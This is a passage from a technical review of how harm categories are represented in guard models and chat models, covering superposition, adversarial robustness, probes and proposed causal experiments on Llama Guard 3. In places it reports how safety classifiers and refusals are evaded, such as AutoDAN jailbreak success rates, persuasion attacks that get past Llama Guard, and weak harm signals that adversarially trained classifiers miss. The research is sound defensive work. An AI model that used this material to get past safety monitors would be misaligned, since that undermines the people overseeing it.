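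Vulnerability increased with the number of features stored per dimension (correlation about 0.99). But it dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, where the ReLU removes the negative interference. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as on the number of features.

The toy network reconstructs its inputs instead of labelling them, so this experiment doesn't measure wrong labels. Making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should weaken the correlation, because inputs with fewer active features should be harder to disturb.

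They also ran the experiment in reverse, training the networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. To find out why, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave the same kind of network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that an adversarially trained safety classifier might miss a harmful text whose only warning sign is weak.

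Researchers can't set the amount of overlap in a real network as they can in a toy model. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more latents (entries in an autoencoder's dictionary) than unaltered images did. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 latents to 351 for the stronger of two kinds of adversarial example. This fits the idea that adversarial changes act through many overlapping features at once, but doesn't prove it.

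### More features and more robustness

If superposition made networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction on image classifiers and found that it often failed. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate a number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. Four equally active latents give F = 4, while F is close to 1 if a single latent accounts for almost everything. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy networks, where the researchers could calculate a reference value from the weights, the estimate correlated with it at 0.94.

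Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% in simple tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with eight neurons lost features in every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gains disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

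These networks became more robust while their measured superposition increased. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist small changes, while one without it has to drop features. If so, a wide guard model might become more robust without losing any harm concepts.

The two groups reached different conclusions about ResNet-18, but they used different photos and metrics, and neither measured interference directly. A network could store more features without disturbing its class scores if the new features barely overlapped with the class directions. The number of effective features also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder, so it is more useful for comparing networks than as an actual count. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether superposition affects robustness at all. Shi and colleagues conclude from the work of all three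 groups that overlap can make networks vulnerable in controlled examples, but that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary deep networks.

### Why worst-case errors differ from ordinary ones

Vulnerability to adversarial examples doesn't imply superposition, because even a classifier with a single concept, and therefore no overlap, is far more sensitive to a change chosen to move its score than to a random one. Suppose the score is the dot product of the input and a weight vector g. A change of length ε along g moves the score by ε|g|, the most possible for that length. A random change of the same length typically moves it by only ε|g|/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so the chosen change moves the score about 55 times as far.

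It also does not imply that superposition causes ordinary errors. Gorton and Lewis note that interference is small on ordinary data but can be significant in the worst case. On ordinary inputs, small amounts of interference from many features mostly cancel, but someone who can choose the features can make them all add up. Overlap that is harmless on almost every ordinary input may therefore still determine the label on a carefully chosen one.

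Measurements on real networks support the distinction between ordinary and worst-case errors. Stevinson and colleagues collected 10,000 photos that an image network labelled correctly but mislabelled after a deliberately chosen change. When they added random noise instead, the network still labelled 98% of the photos correctly. In their bottleneck experiment, the vision transformer's ordinary accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points, while its worst-case accuracy varied by about two.

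For safety classifiers, worst-case results are most relevant when people deliberately disguise harmful requests. They explain little about why a classifier flags a nurse's question about overdoses, because the nurse isn't searching for the wording most likely to cause an error. Even for deliberate evasion, the image results may not carry over to text, because an attacker can imperceptibly change thousands of pixels at once but can only change text by replacing, adding or removing whole characters or words.

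### Experiments on ordinary errors

Too few dimensions can cause ordinary errors by making a class impossible to choose. Suppose a network picks the class with the highest dot product, and the direction of one class is a weighted average of the directions of the others. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed the highest of them, and the network never chooses that class. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) examined this problem in language models, which choose among far more tokens than they have dimensions, and reported that it rarely occurs in practice.

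Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a link between overlap and ordinary errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They made 500 pictures of simple objects using 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and calculated each feature's share of the features in those pictures. The superposition score for each pair of features was the sum of both features' shares across the 1,000 most selective neurons. They averaged CLIP's output for each feature and counted a picture as misclassified if its output was closest to the average for the wrong feature.

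Pairs with higher scores had higher misclassification rates, but the researchers describe the link as "a weak correlation" and give no coefficient. A more basic problem is that the score doesn't depend on whether the same neurons respond to both features. The score for red and square is the total for red plus the total for square, so a neuron that responds only to red adds 1, and so does a neuron that responds equally to both. Even a strong correlation therefore wouldn't have shown that shared neurons cause errors.

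Language models may also remove some interference before it affects their output. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) altered the early activations of six general language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the effect near the last layer. Small alterations had little effect. The models were somewhat more sensitive to alterations along the direction of one concept, such as gender, than to mixtures of two concepts. Based on their fitted curves, an even mixture of the two had to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. This is consistent with later layers suppressing interference while preserving real features. Guard models built on such language models may do the same.

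In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the angles between concepts predict errors on ordinary inputs, which they wouldn't if later layers removed all interference. The researchers trained small networks to carry out commands that combine words such as "jump", "left" and "twice", showing them between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. For each word, they averaged the network's activations over commands containing it, then used the angles between these averages to rank commands by expected interference. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most overlap, and rose almost steadily as the researchers added commands with less overlap.

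Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained language models, both for questions that require two facts and for facts in different languages. The angle between the activations for a fact in English and the directions typical of Spanish text helped predict whether the model could recall the fact in Spanish. The raw angles mostly reflected the topic and format of the prompts, so the researchers first subtracted the average activations of similar prompts. Angles between harm categories could be misleading for the same reason, for example if the fraud examples are mostly emails and the hate examples are mostly social media posts.

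Lu and colleagues measured the angles but didn't change them, so similar meanings could still explain both the overlap and the errors. The training data may also contain few examples that show how to combine certain concepts.

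## Telling interference apart from other causes of error

An error that looks like interference can have at least three other causes. Suppose a guard model labels the message "Pay me by Friday or you'll regret it" as hate, although Llama Guard's list places threats under non-violent crimes.

The mistake could come from interference. The model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, so that its direction for hate happens to overlap with its directions for threats, debts or deadlines. The message would then score on hate without containing any.

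A misclassification could also come from meaning that two categories share. Threats and hate both express hostility, and the model may use one representation of hostility for both, which makes their directions overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural interference, as opposed to incidental interference.

The model may also have learned an accidental cue, for example if most of the hateful texts in its training data were short, angry messages addressed to "you". *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that was supposed to judge a chatbot's responses but learned a shortcut. Nearly all the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well by looking only at the user's prompt. When the researchers gave it a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of these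 pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 responses that broke the link between prompt and label, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. False alarms fell by 38% with the network's width unchanged, so the model didn't need more dimensions to avoid those errors.

Finally, the category definitions may overlap or the label may be wrong. If the sender chose the victim because of her religion, "hate" is a reasonable answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that ambiguous or arguably wrong labels accounted for a substantial share of one guard model's apparent errors.

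### What each cause would predict

| | Lack of dimensions | Shared meaning | Accidental cues | Definitions or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which categories does the classifier confuse? | any with overlapping directions, related or not | related ones | ones whose training examples look alike | ones whose definitions overlap or that annotators mix up |
| Do other models make the same errors? | yes, if their training data lead to a similar arrangement | yes | yes, if their training data contain the same cue | yes, on the same test labels |
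| Do errors increase with more concepts in the text? | yes | only if the added concepts are related | only if they bring in the cue | yes, if the text then fits several categories |
| Do errors decrease with width? | yes | not much | not much | no |
| Does a bag-of-words classifier make the same errors? | no, except by coincidence | some of them | yes, if the cue is a word | often |

Varying the number of concepts and the width together is more informative than varying either alone. Under Guo and colleagues' formula, doubling both should leave interference unchanged, as long as features far outnumber dimensions. None of the other causes would be expected to produce this trade-off.

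To test for interference, researchers should add harmless, unrelated details to a text, such as a city or a song. Adding more harms instead would also give annotators more ways to disagree. Because longer texts may contain more accidental cues, the comparison text should match the expanded text's length by repeating details from the original.

A drop in errors as models get wider is weaker evidence of interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the output layers, which have one direction for each token, of four families of general language models. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width, as theory predicts. But the wider models in these families also have more layers. A wider guard model might make fewer errors because of its extra depth, or because it has learned finer distinctions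 in meaning.

A bag-of-words classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text, ignoring their order. It has no hidden layer in which concepts could share dimensions, so if it makes the same errors as a guard model, interference isn't needed to explain them. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a similar control for probes, namely the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the texts.

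Even if the errors differ, interference may not be the cause, because a guard model also uses context that a bag-of-words classifier ignores. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes on general language models with requests from a new source. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word counts, so the probes were using more than individual words.

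### Why familiar confusions reveal little

When a classifier confuses related categories, the cause may be their shared meaning or a shortage of dimensions. Networks that are short of dimensions may also place related concepts close together, as the word network of Prieto and colleagues and the image classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues did. Either explanation could account for a similar grouping of harms in chat models. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that hate and crime rely on many of the same weights in Qwen3-8B, as do medical and legal requests, and that Llama 3.1 8B has a weaker version of the same pattern. Confusion between unrelated categories is better evidence of a shortage, provided that researchers can rule out an accidental cue.

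Knowing that several models make the same errors also does little to distinguish interference from other causes, because overlap caused by a shortage of dimensions can recur from model to model. In the vision transformer of Stevinson and colleagues, the overlaps between the ten classes were most consistent across training runs when the shortage was most severe. They correlated at 0.80 with ten dimensions and at 0.99 with two.

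Language models share many errors too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 general language models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25 for their written answers and 0.28 for probes on their activations. With one type of probe, it was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. This is slight evidence against interference as an explanation, because more accurate models tend to be wider, and wider models should have less interference.

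Models could share errors because they learned from similar text, because some questions are misleading, or because the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested the last explanation by auditing the answer key for questions that asked small language models to estimate quantities. The audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause. The same audit would work for the labels of a safety test set.

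### What a successful probe establishes

Suppose a probe finds a direction for hate in a guard model and detects hate with 99% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose a category. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature:

| Level | Claim | Example for hate in a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations carry information about the feature | Some decoder predicts hate better with the activations than without them |
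| L2, accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe measures hate accurately |
| L3, identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale | The probe's direction is the one along which the model stores hate |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves behaviour | The guard gives the same verdicts when it runs on the reconstruction |
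| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Reducing hate in the activations makes the guard choose its code less often |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to | It predicts which new texts the guard will mistake for hate |

Each level requires different evidence, and a claim at a higher level doesn't always imply the claims at all the lower ones. A successful probe supports a claim at L1 or L2. The claim that overlap causes wrong verdicts is at L5, so supporting it requires an experiment that changes the overlap.

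Networks contain a lot of information they don't use. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) adds that trained networks can incidentally encode properties they don't need for their task. Even when a network uses a feature, one part that detects it may matter little. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, removing a neuron that detected French text increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

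### An experiment on a guard model

An experiment on Llama Guard 3 8B could test the causal claim in six steps.

1. Write matched pairs for every category. Each pair consists of a harmful and a harmless text with the same topic, format and length, and as many of the same words as possible. Length matters because it alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for one model in one of the scenarios that Li and colleagues tested. Several annotators should label the texts using the guard's own category descriptions, and the researchers should set aside any text on which they disagree. Half of the pairs serve to estimate directions and half to count errors, with all variants of a text in the same half.

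2. Estimate the category directions. Run the guard on the first half, supplying "unsafe" as the first line of its answer, and record the activations just before it writes a category code. Supplying this line makes the harmless texts comparable with the harmful ones. For each category, subtract the harmless text's activations from the harmful text's in every pair, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out.

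3. Compute the cosines between all 91 pairs of categories. To see how noisy they are, estimate each direction twice from separate texts and compare the two estimates. If their cosine is only 0.7, small differences between the other cosines mean little.

4. Compare the cosines with a confusion matrix from the second half, a table that shows how often the guard gives each code to texts from each category. The guard may label threats as hate more often than it labels hate as threats, but the cosine is the same both ways. Averaging the two error rates would lose information. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) found that such averaging altered the geometry inferred from human and machine confusions in image recognition. A better comparison for each error uses the guard's own output weights to calculate how far the direction for threats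 raises the score of the code for hate, and vice versa.

5. Remove the overlap between two categories that the guard confuses. If T and H are the directions for threats and hate, c is their cosine, and t and h are the strengths of the two concepts in a text, the edited activations are

   x′ = x − c(tH + hT)

The strengths have to come from probes that cancel the interference between the two concepts, like the probe (1, −0.75) in the earlier example. With a cosine of 0.6, a text containing only a threat scores 1 on threats and 0.6 on hate before the edit, and 0.64 and 0 after it. A text containing both concepts scores 0.64 on each after the edit. In this simple readout, lowering the threshold in proportion makes up for the weaker signal. In the guard itself, researchers can scale the two concepts back up.

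6. Count category confusions, false alarms and misses again on the same texts. Then repeat the count after subtracting random directions instead of H and T.

Deleting everything T and H have in common would be a poor test, because it could remove the evidence that the text is harmful at all. Later layers may also recreate the overlap after an edit. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how to prevent this for a single direction in a language model by removing that direction at three points in every layer. The guard experiment would similarly have to repeat its edit in later layers, using directions estimated for each layer.

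The idea of removing a property and measuring the change in behaviour comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020). As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains, the control in that method removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. This control may be too easy to pass in a network with 4,096 dimensions, because a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of the squared length of the activations, so removing it would hardly affect any model. In the guard experiment, each random change should therefore be as large as the real one.

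An edit can also reduce one kind of error by damaging the classifier. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes suppressing neurons in a guard model to stop it from relying on an accidental cue. For cues at the start of a text, measured reliance fell to zero, but the guard's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, fell from 75.85% to 41.56%. Suppressing neurons and attention heads together avoided this damage. In general language models, Li and colleagues compared three ways of measuring causal effects and found that they ranked the effects differently in all four model families. At least two methods should therefore agree before anyone draws a conclusion about a guard.

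If removing the overlap reduces confusion between threats and hate, and equally large random changes don't, the overlap was causing some of those errors. If nothing changes, later layers were probably filtering it out. Misses might increase if the overlap was helping the guard recognise a concept from its context, as it did for "Christmas" in the word network.

Fewer errors after the edit wouldn't show that the guard lacked dimensions, because the edit also removes overlap from shared meaning. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train guards of different widths, for example 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, with the same data, number of layers and weight decay. Weight decay matters because it changed the number of features stored in the toy models of Liu and colleagues. Between the narrowest and the widest guard, the typical size of random interference should fall by half,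 while overlap from shared meaning should level off above zero. Inserting a bottleneck into an existing guard would take less compute, but it would only show the effect of an artificial shortage, not whether the guard already had one.

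## The harm direction that categories share and the part that differs

Two research groups have measured directions for many categories of harm at once, working with general chat models rather than guard models. One found that the directions were nearly the same. The other subtracted what the directions had in common and tested what was left.

Harm categories share a general harm direction, which separates harmful from harmless text when all categories are pooled. Subtracting this direction from a category's own direction leaves the category residual.

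### Fifty-five probes with one main direction

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model built on the same base as Llama Guard 3. The study took harmful questions from CatQA, a dataset with 11 categories of harm and five subcategories in each, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each of the 55 subcategories, it trained a linear probe at every layer to tell ten of that subcategory's questions from ten ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless requests. Each probe used the output of the layer's attention step, which gathers information from other tokens.

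On held-out data from the same sources, the probes were about 90% accurate on average, with a mean AUROC of about 0.97. The researchers then asked how many directions they would need to describe all 55 lists of weights. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the lists' total squared length (their "energy") each one accounts for. The effective rank at 95% is the smallest m for which

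(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

where σ₁² is the energy along the first direction, σ₂² the energy along the second, and so on. In every layer except the second-to-last, the effective rank was 1.

Having 95% of the energy in the first direction is a strong result. If all 55 harm vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine c, the first direction would account for (1 + 54c)/55 of the energy, so reaching 95% would require a cosine of about 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees, between every pair. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar but weaker pattern.

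Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate, with a mean AUROC of about 0.96, which suggests that harm occupies more than one direction. They also resembled each other, though less closely than the original probes did. In every layer, one direction accounted for at least 84% of the new probes' energy.

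The activations contain at least two directions that separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones, which is consistent with the probes having an effective rank of 1. Suppose harmful texts have a value of 1 on two activations and harmless texts have 0 on both. If all 55 probes use the first activation, their effective rank is 1. After researchers remove that activation, all 55 can use the second. The effective rank describes how similar the probes are to each other, so the information about harm can take up many more dimensions than the effective rank indicates.

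The probes did much worse on new data. Shah and colleagues combined them into one classifier by taking the highest of the 55 scores, and tested it on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even though maths problems should be easy to tell from harmful requests. The classifier recognised the harmful requests fairly well in the middle layers but missed many in the first and last layers. Part of the loss may come from the threshold, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another.

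They also tested whether the main direction affects the chat model's behaviour. Subtracting a multiple of it from Llama's activations cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting past a model's refusals, from 94% to 50%. The rate stayed at 100% in Qwen. Deleting the direction raised the share of safe responses to another set of 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, and deleting all 55 directions had the same effect. A change of two responses is too small to show that deleting one direction is as effective as deleting all 55.

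### Whether the probes detected harm

Ten questions are very few for a linear probe with 4,096 weights, which can almost always separate 20 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on held-out data is more informative, but Shah and colleagues held out only a tenth of the data. If they split the data by prompt, that is one harmful and one harmless prompt per subcategory. If they split it by token, words from the same prompt appeared in both training and testing.

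A more serious problem is that all the probes had the same kind of harmless text to compare with. Let mₖ be the average activations for subcategory k, m the average over all 55 subcategories, and b the average for the Alpaca instructions. The simplest direction for subcategory k runs from b to mₖ, and

mₖ − b = (m − b) + (mₖ − m)

The first bracket is the same for every subcategory. It includes both what makes the CatQA questions harmful and every other difference between CatQA and Alpaca, such as subject, length and phrasing. Trained probes don't follow these averages exactly, but they can all use the same differences.

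Subtracting the same harmless average from each subcategory's average can create a shared direction among unrelated harms. Suppose the subcategory averages each lie one unit from a central point, in mutually perpendicular directions, and the harmless average lies B units from that point in a direction perpendicular to all of them. The cosine between any two subcategory directions is then B²/(1 + B²). The cosine is 0.5 when B is 1 and 0.95 when B is 4.4, which is high enough to give an effective rank of 1.

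Some of the results suggest that the probes measured something other than harm. CatQA's subcategories include tax planning and retirement planning, which are hardly harmful in the way child abuse is. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that models refused more than 80% of the questions in only seven of the 11 categories. Tailored financial advice, the category that contains tax planning, was not among the seven. Yet Shah and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between subcategories. If the probes had measured harm, the tax-planning probe would probably have done worse than the others.

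The words that triggered the probes also suggest that the categories share a harm direction. Shah and colleagues ran five of the probes on 300 passages from a dataset of web text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The weapon probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words: "Talal", "the", "Halifax", "security", "Fairfield", "spokesman", "beyond", "precise" and "experience". The two probes' scores for each word differed by at most 0.01. Only "security" has an obvious connection with either subject. The remaining word on each list was the one that best fitted the category: "terrorism" for the weapon probe and "hardware" for the data-theft probe.

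The word lists for the racial-hate and data-theft probes at layer 19 had no words in common, which is surprising if the probes' directions nearly coincide. This could happen if the words in these passages differ little along the shared direction, because the small part of each direction that isn't shared would then determine their order.

The small part that differs between probes did not follow the meaning of the categories. Shah and colleagues sorted the 55 lists of weights into clusters and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories, using an index that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index averaged 0.0003 across all layers and peaked at 0.07. The probe for racial hate was therefore no more likely to be grouped with the one for religious intolerance than with the one for spyware. With ten questions per probe, much of the difference between probes may be noise.

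Maruyama and Pace (2026) tested the effect of the harmless text more directly in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*. They followed the general language model Olmo 3 7B through 39 stages of its training, using 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories and, like Shah and colleagues, harmless prompts from Alpaca. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly near the start of training, when the model could not yet have learned what harm is, and some of the relations between categories were already visible.

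When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUROC at early stages fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. They also tested harmless prompts made by replacing the harmful content in harmful prompts while keeping their structure. On these, the untrained model scored close to chance, and the score rose during training. The fully trained model therefore does represent something about harm, but a comparison with Alpaca greatly overstates how much of the measured direction represents harm.

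With far more prompts per category than Shah and colleagues had, the seven directions did not collapse into one. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy violation was the clear outlier. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions moved hate speech and privacy somewhat closer to general harm. Further training can therefore change how much categories overlap without changing the network's width.

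Harm probes often perform poorly on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 99.5% accurate on data like its training set but 29.0% accurate on HarmBench. Shah and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence that their 55 probes resemble each other, but weaker evidence that the model stores 55 harms along one direction.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

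Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests of every kind, and this too could make harm categories look alike. If researchers record activations just before the model refuses, the directions for fraud and hate will both contain a refusal signal, even if the model represents the two harms very differently.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal by comparing a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input. The two positions differ because a few formatting tokens follow the instruction. The comparison covered models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families and included cases in which the model wrongly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

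Zhao and colleagues report that accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful instructions at the last token of the instruction, but resembled other accepted instructions at the last token of the input. The first position therefore mainly reflects harm and the second mainly reflects refusal. They also report that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

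A "reply inversion task" tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions also differ in their effects. The model reads an instruction, is asked whether it could cause harm, and must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction such as baking a cake, the answer should be "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

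Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions also vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. How much the categories seem to overlap therefore depends on the token at which researchers measure them. Researchers usually used the last token of the input, which may lead them to conclude that a model hardly distinguishes between harms when it has only chosen the same response to all of them.

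This also matters for activation probes. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the activations at the last token of the instruction. It was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

### Subtracting the shared direction

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems. It measured harm at the last token of the instruction, and it paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had a similar topic and sentence form. For example, it paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request for heirloom tomatoes. Subtracting one prompt's representation from the other's cancels much of the effect of wording.

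The study collected 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 from all categories together. Pairs were kept only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts in a category gives that category's harm vector, v_c. The average difference in the pooled set gives the general harm vector, v_g. If g is v_g scaled to length 1, the category residual is

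r_c = v_c − (v_c·g)g

The formula subtracts the part of the category vector that lies along g, the general harm direction, so the residual is perpendicular to g at the layer where the researchers calculate it.

To see what the subtraction achieves, suppose the vectors for threats and hate both have length 1 and extend 0.9 along g. By Pythagoras, each residual has length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. If ρ is the cosine between the two residuals, the cosine between the category vectors is

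0.9 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.44 × ρ = 0.81 + 0.19ρ

Even if the residuals are perpendicular (ρ = 0), the category vectors have a cosine of 0.81. If the residuals point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine is still 0.62. The high cosine comes almost entirely from the shared part, so it is a poor measure of how well a classifier could tell threats from hate.

Only the residuals can distinguish the two categories. Suppose a classifier scores each category by taking the dot product of the activations x with its vector, and picks the higher score. The difference between the scores is

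x·(v_threats − v_hate) = x·(r_threats − r_hate)

because the shared part is the same in both and cancels. However strongly a text registers as harmful in general, that strength doesn't affect the choice.

A text with only a threat, at full strength, scores 1 on threats and 0.81 on hate. Picking the higher score gives the right answer, but a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly add hate. A threat probe that cancels the reading from hate needs a length of about 1.7, and it amplifies random noise by the same factor. In the earlier example, where the cosine was 0.6, the length was 1.25. Categories that share most of their direction are harder to tell apart, but a probe can still separate them if the residuals are reliable.

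The example also shows why accuracy against harmless text is a poor test of a category probe. A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, further training rotated the safety direction of several language models by up to 35 degrees, but the old probes still had a similar AUROC. Similarly, a probe for hate could separate threats from harmless text almost as well as a probe for threats. To show that it detects hate in particular, researchers have to test it on other kinds of harm.

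### Why this overlap is not evidence of superposition

In the example, threats and hate overlap because both are harmful. Three perpendicular directions can describe the same activations: one for harm in general, one for what is specific to threats and one for what is specific to hate. A text with a threat has a value of 0.9 on the first, 0.44 on the second and 0 on the third. Because the directions are perpendicular, a probe along any of them measures its feature without interference from the other two. The three features fit in three dimensions, so nothing is in superposition, even though the vectors for threats and hate have a cosine of 0.81. By the same reasoning, a general harm direction and 11 category residuals need at most 12 dimensions.

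The overlap of 0.81 is also evidence against a simple shortage of dimensions, since it is roughly 50 times the typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. It doesn't rule out a shortage, because crowding can also make the directions for related concepts more similar, as it did in the word network of Prieto and colleagues.

The residuals would be a better place to look, particularly those of categories with unrelated meanings. However, subtracting the general harm vector affects the angles between the residuals. If that vector is the average of the 11 category vectors, the residuals add up to zero. When they all have the same length, the average cosine between two of them is exactly −1/10. This is about six times the size of a typical random overlap, and it comes from the arithmetic alone. A researcher who didn't allow for it might mistake it for the opposite pairs that appear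 in toy models of superposition.

### What the category residuals do

Park and colleagues tested whether residuals contain only the topic of a category or also some of its harmfulness. They ran the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, adding a category residual to the activations at the instruction tokens. They then measured how much more often the model answered that the instruction could cause harm.

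The residuals for hate and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. A model can still represent malware as harmful when the malware residual has little effect, because the harmfulness may lie almost entirely along the shared direction, leaving only the subject of computer code in the residual.

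In a second experiment, the researchers added the residuals to ordinary requests and counted refusals. They compared the order of the 11 categories between models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Models compared | Ranking by judged harm | Ranking by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
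| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The residuals that make an instruction seem harmful are much the same across models, but the ones that lead to a refusal vary more. In Qwen, using refusals to measure harm would rank the hate and illegal-activity categories in the wrong order. The hate residual raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The illegal-activity residual raised judged harm by only 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1% of requests.

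The agreement between models suggests that the residuals contain more than noise, an advance on the probes of Shah and colleagues. It doesn't show where the pattern comes from, because chat models learn from similar text and the matched pairs are imperfect. Cannabis and tomatoes, for example, differ in more than harmful intent. One of the hate pairs contrasts a post mocking an ethnic group with a post celebrating one, so the residual for hate may include hostility or negative tone in general.

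Park and colleagues also scaled every residual to the same length before adding it. This makes the categories comparable but removes the differences in size that residuals have in real text, where one with a strong effect in the experiment may be too small to matter often. The percentages can't be compared between models, because Qwen needed more than twice the steering strength of the other two before it showed much change.

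If the hate residual does contain harmfulness, a harmless text could register as harmful because it shares something with hate, even without any general harm signal at that layer. The experiment produces this error artificially by adding the residual to requests unrelated to hate. It does not test whether ordinary texts about racism or religion contain enough of the residual to cause false alarms.

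### How a perpendicular direction can raise general harm later

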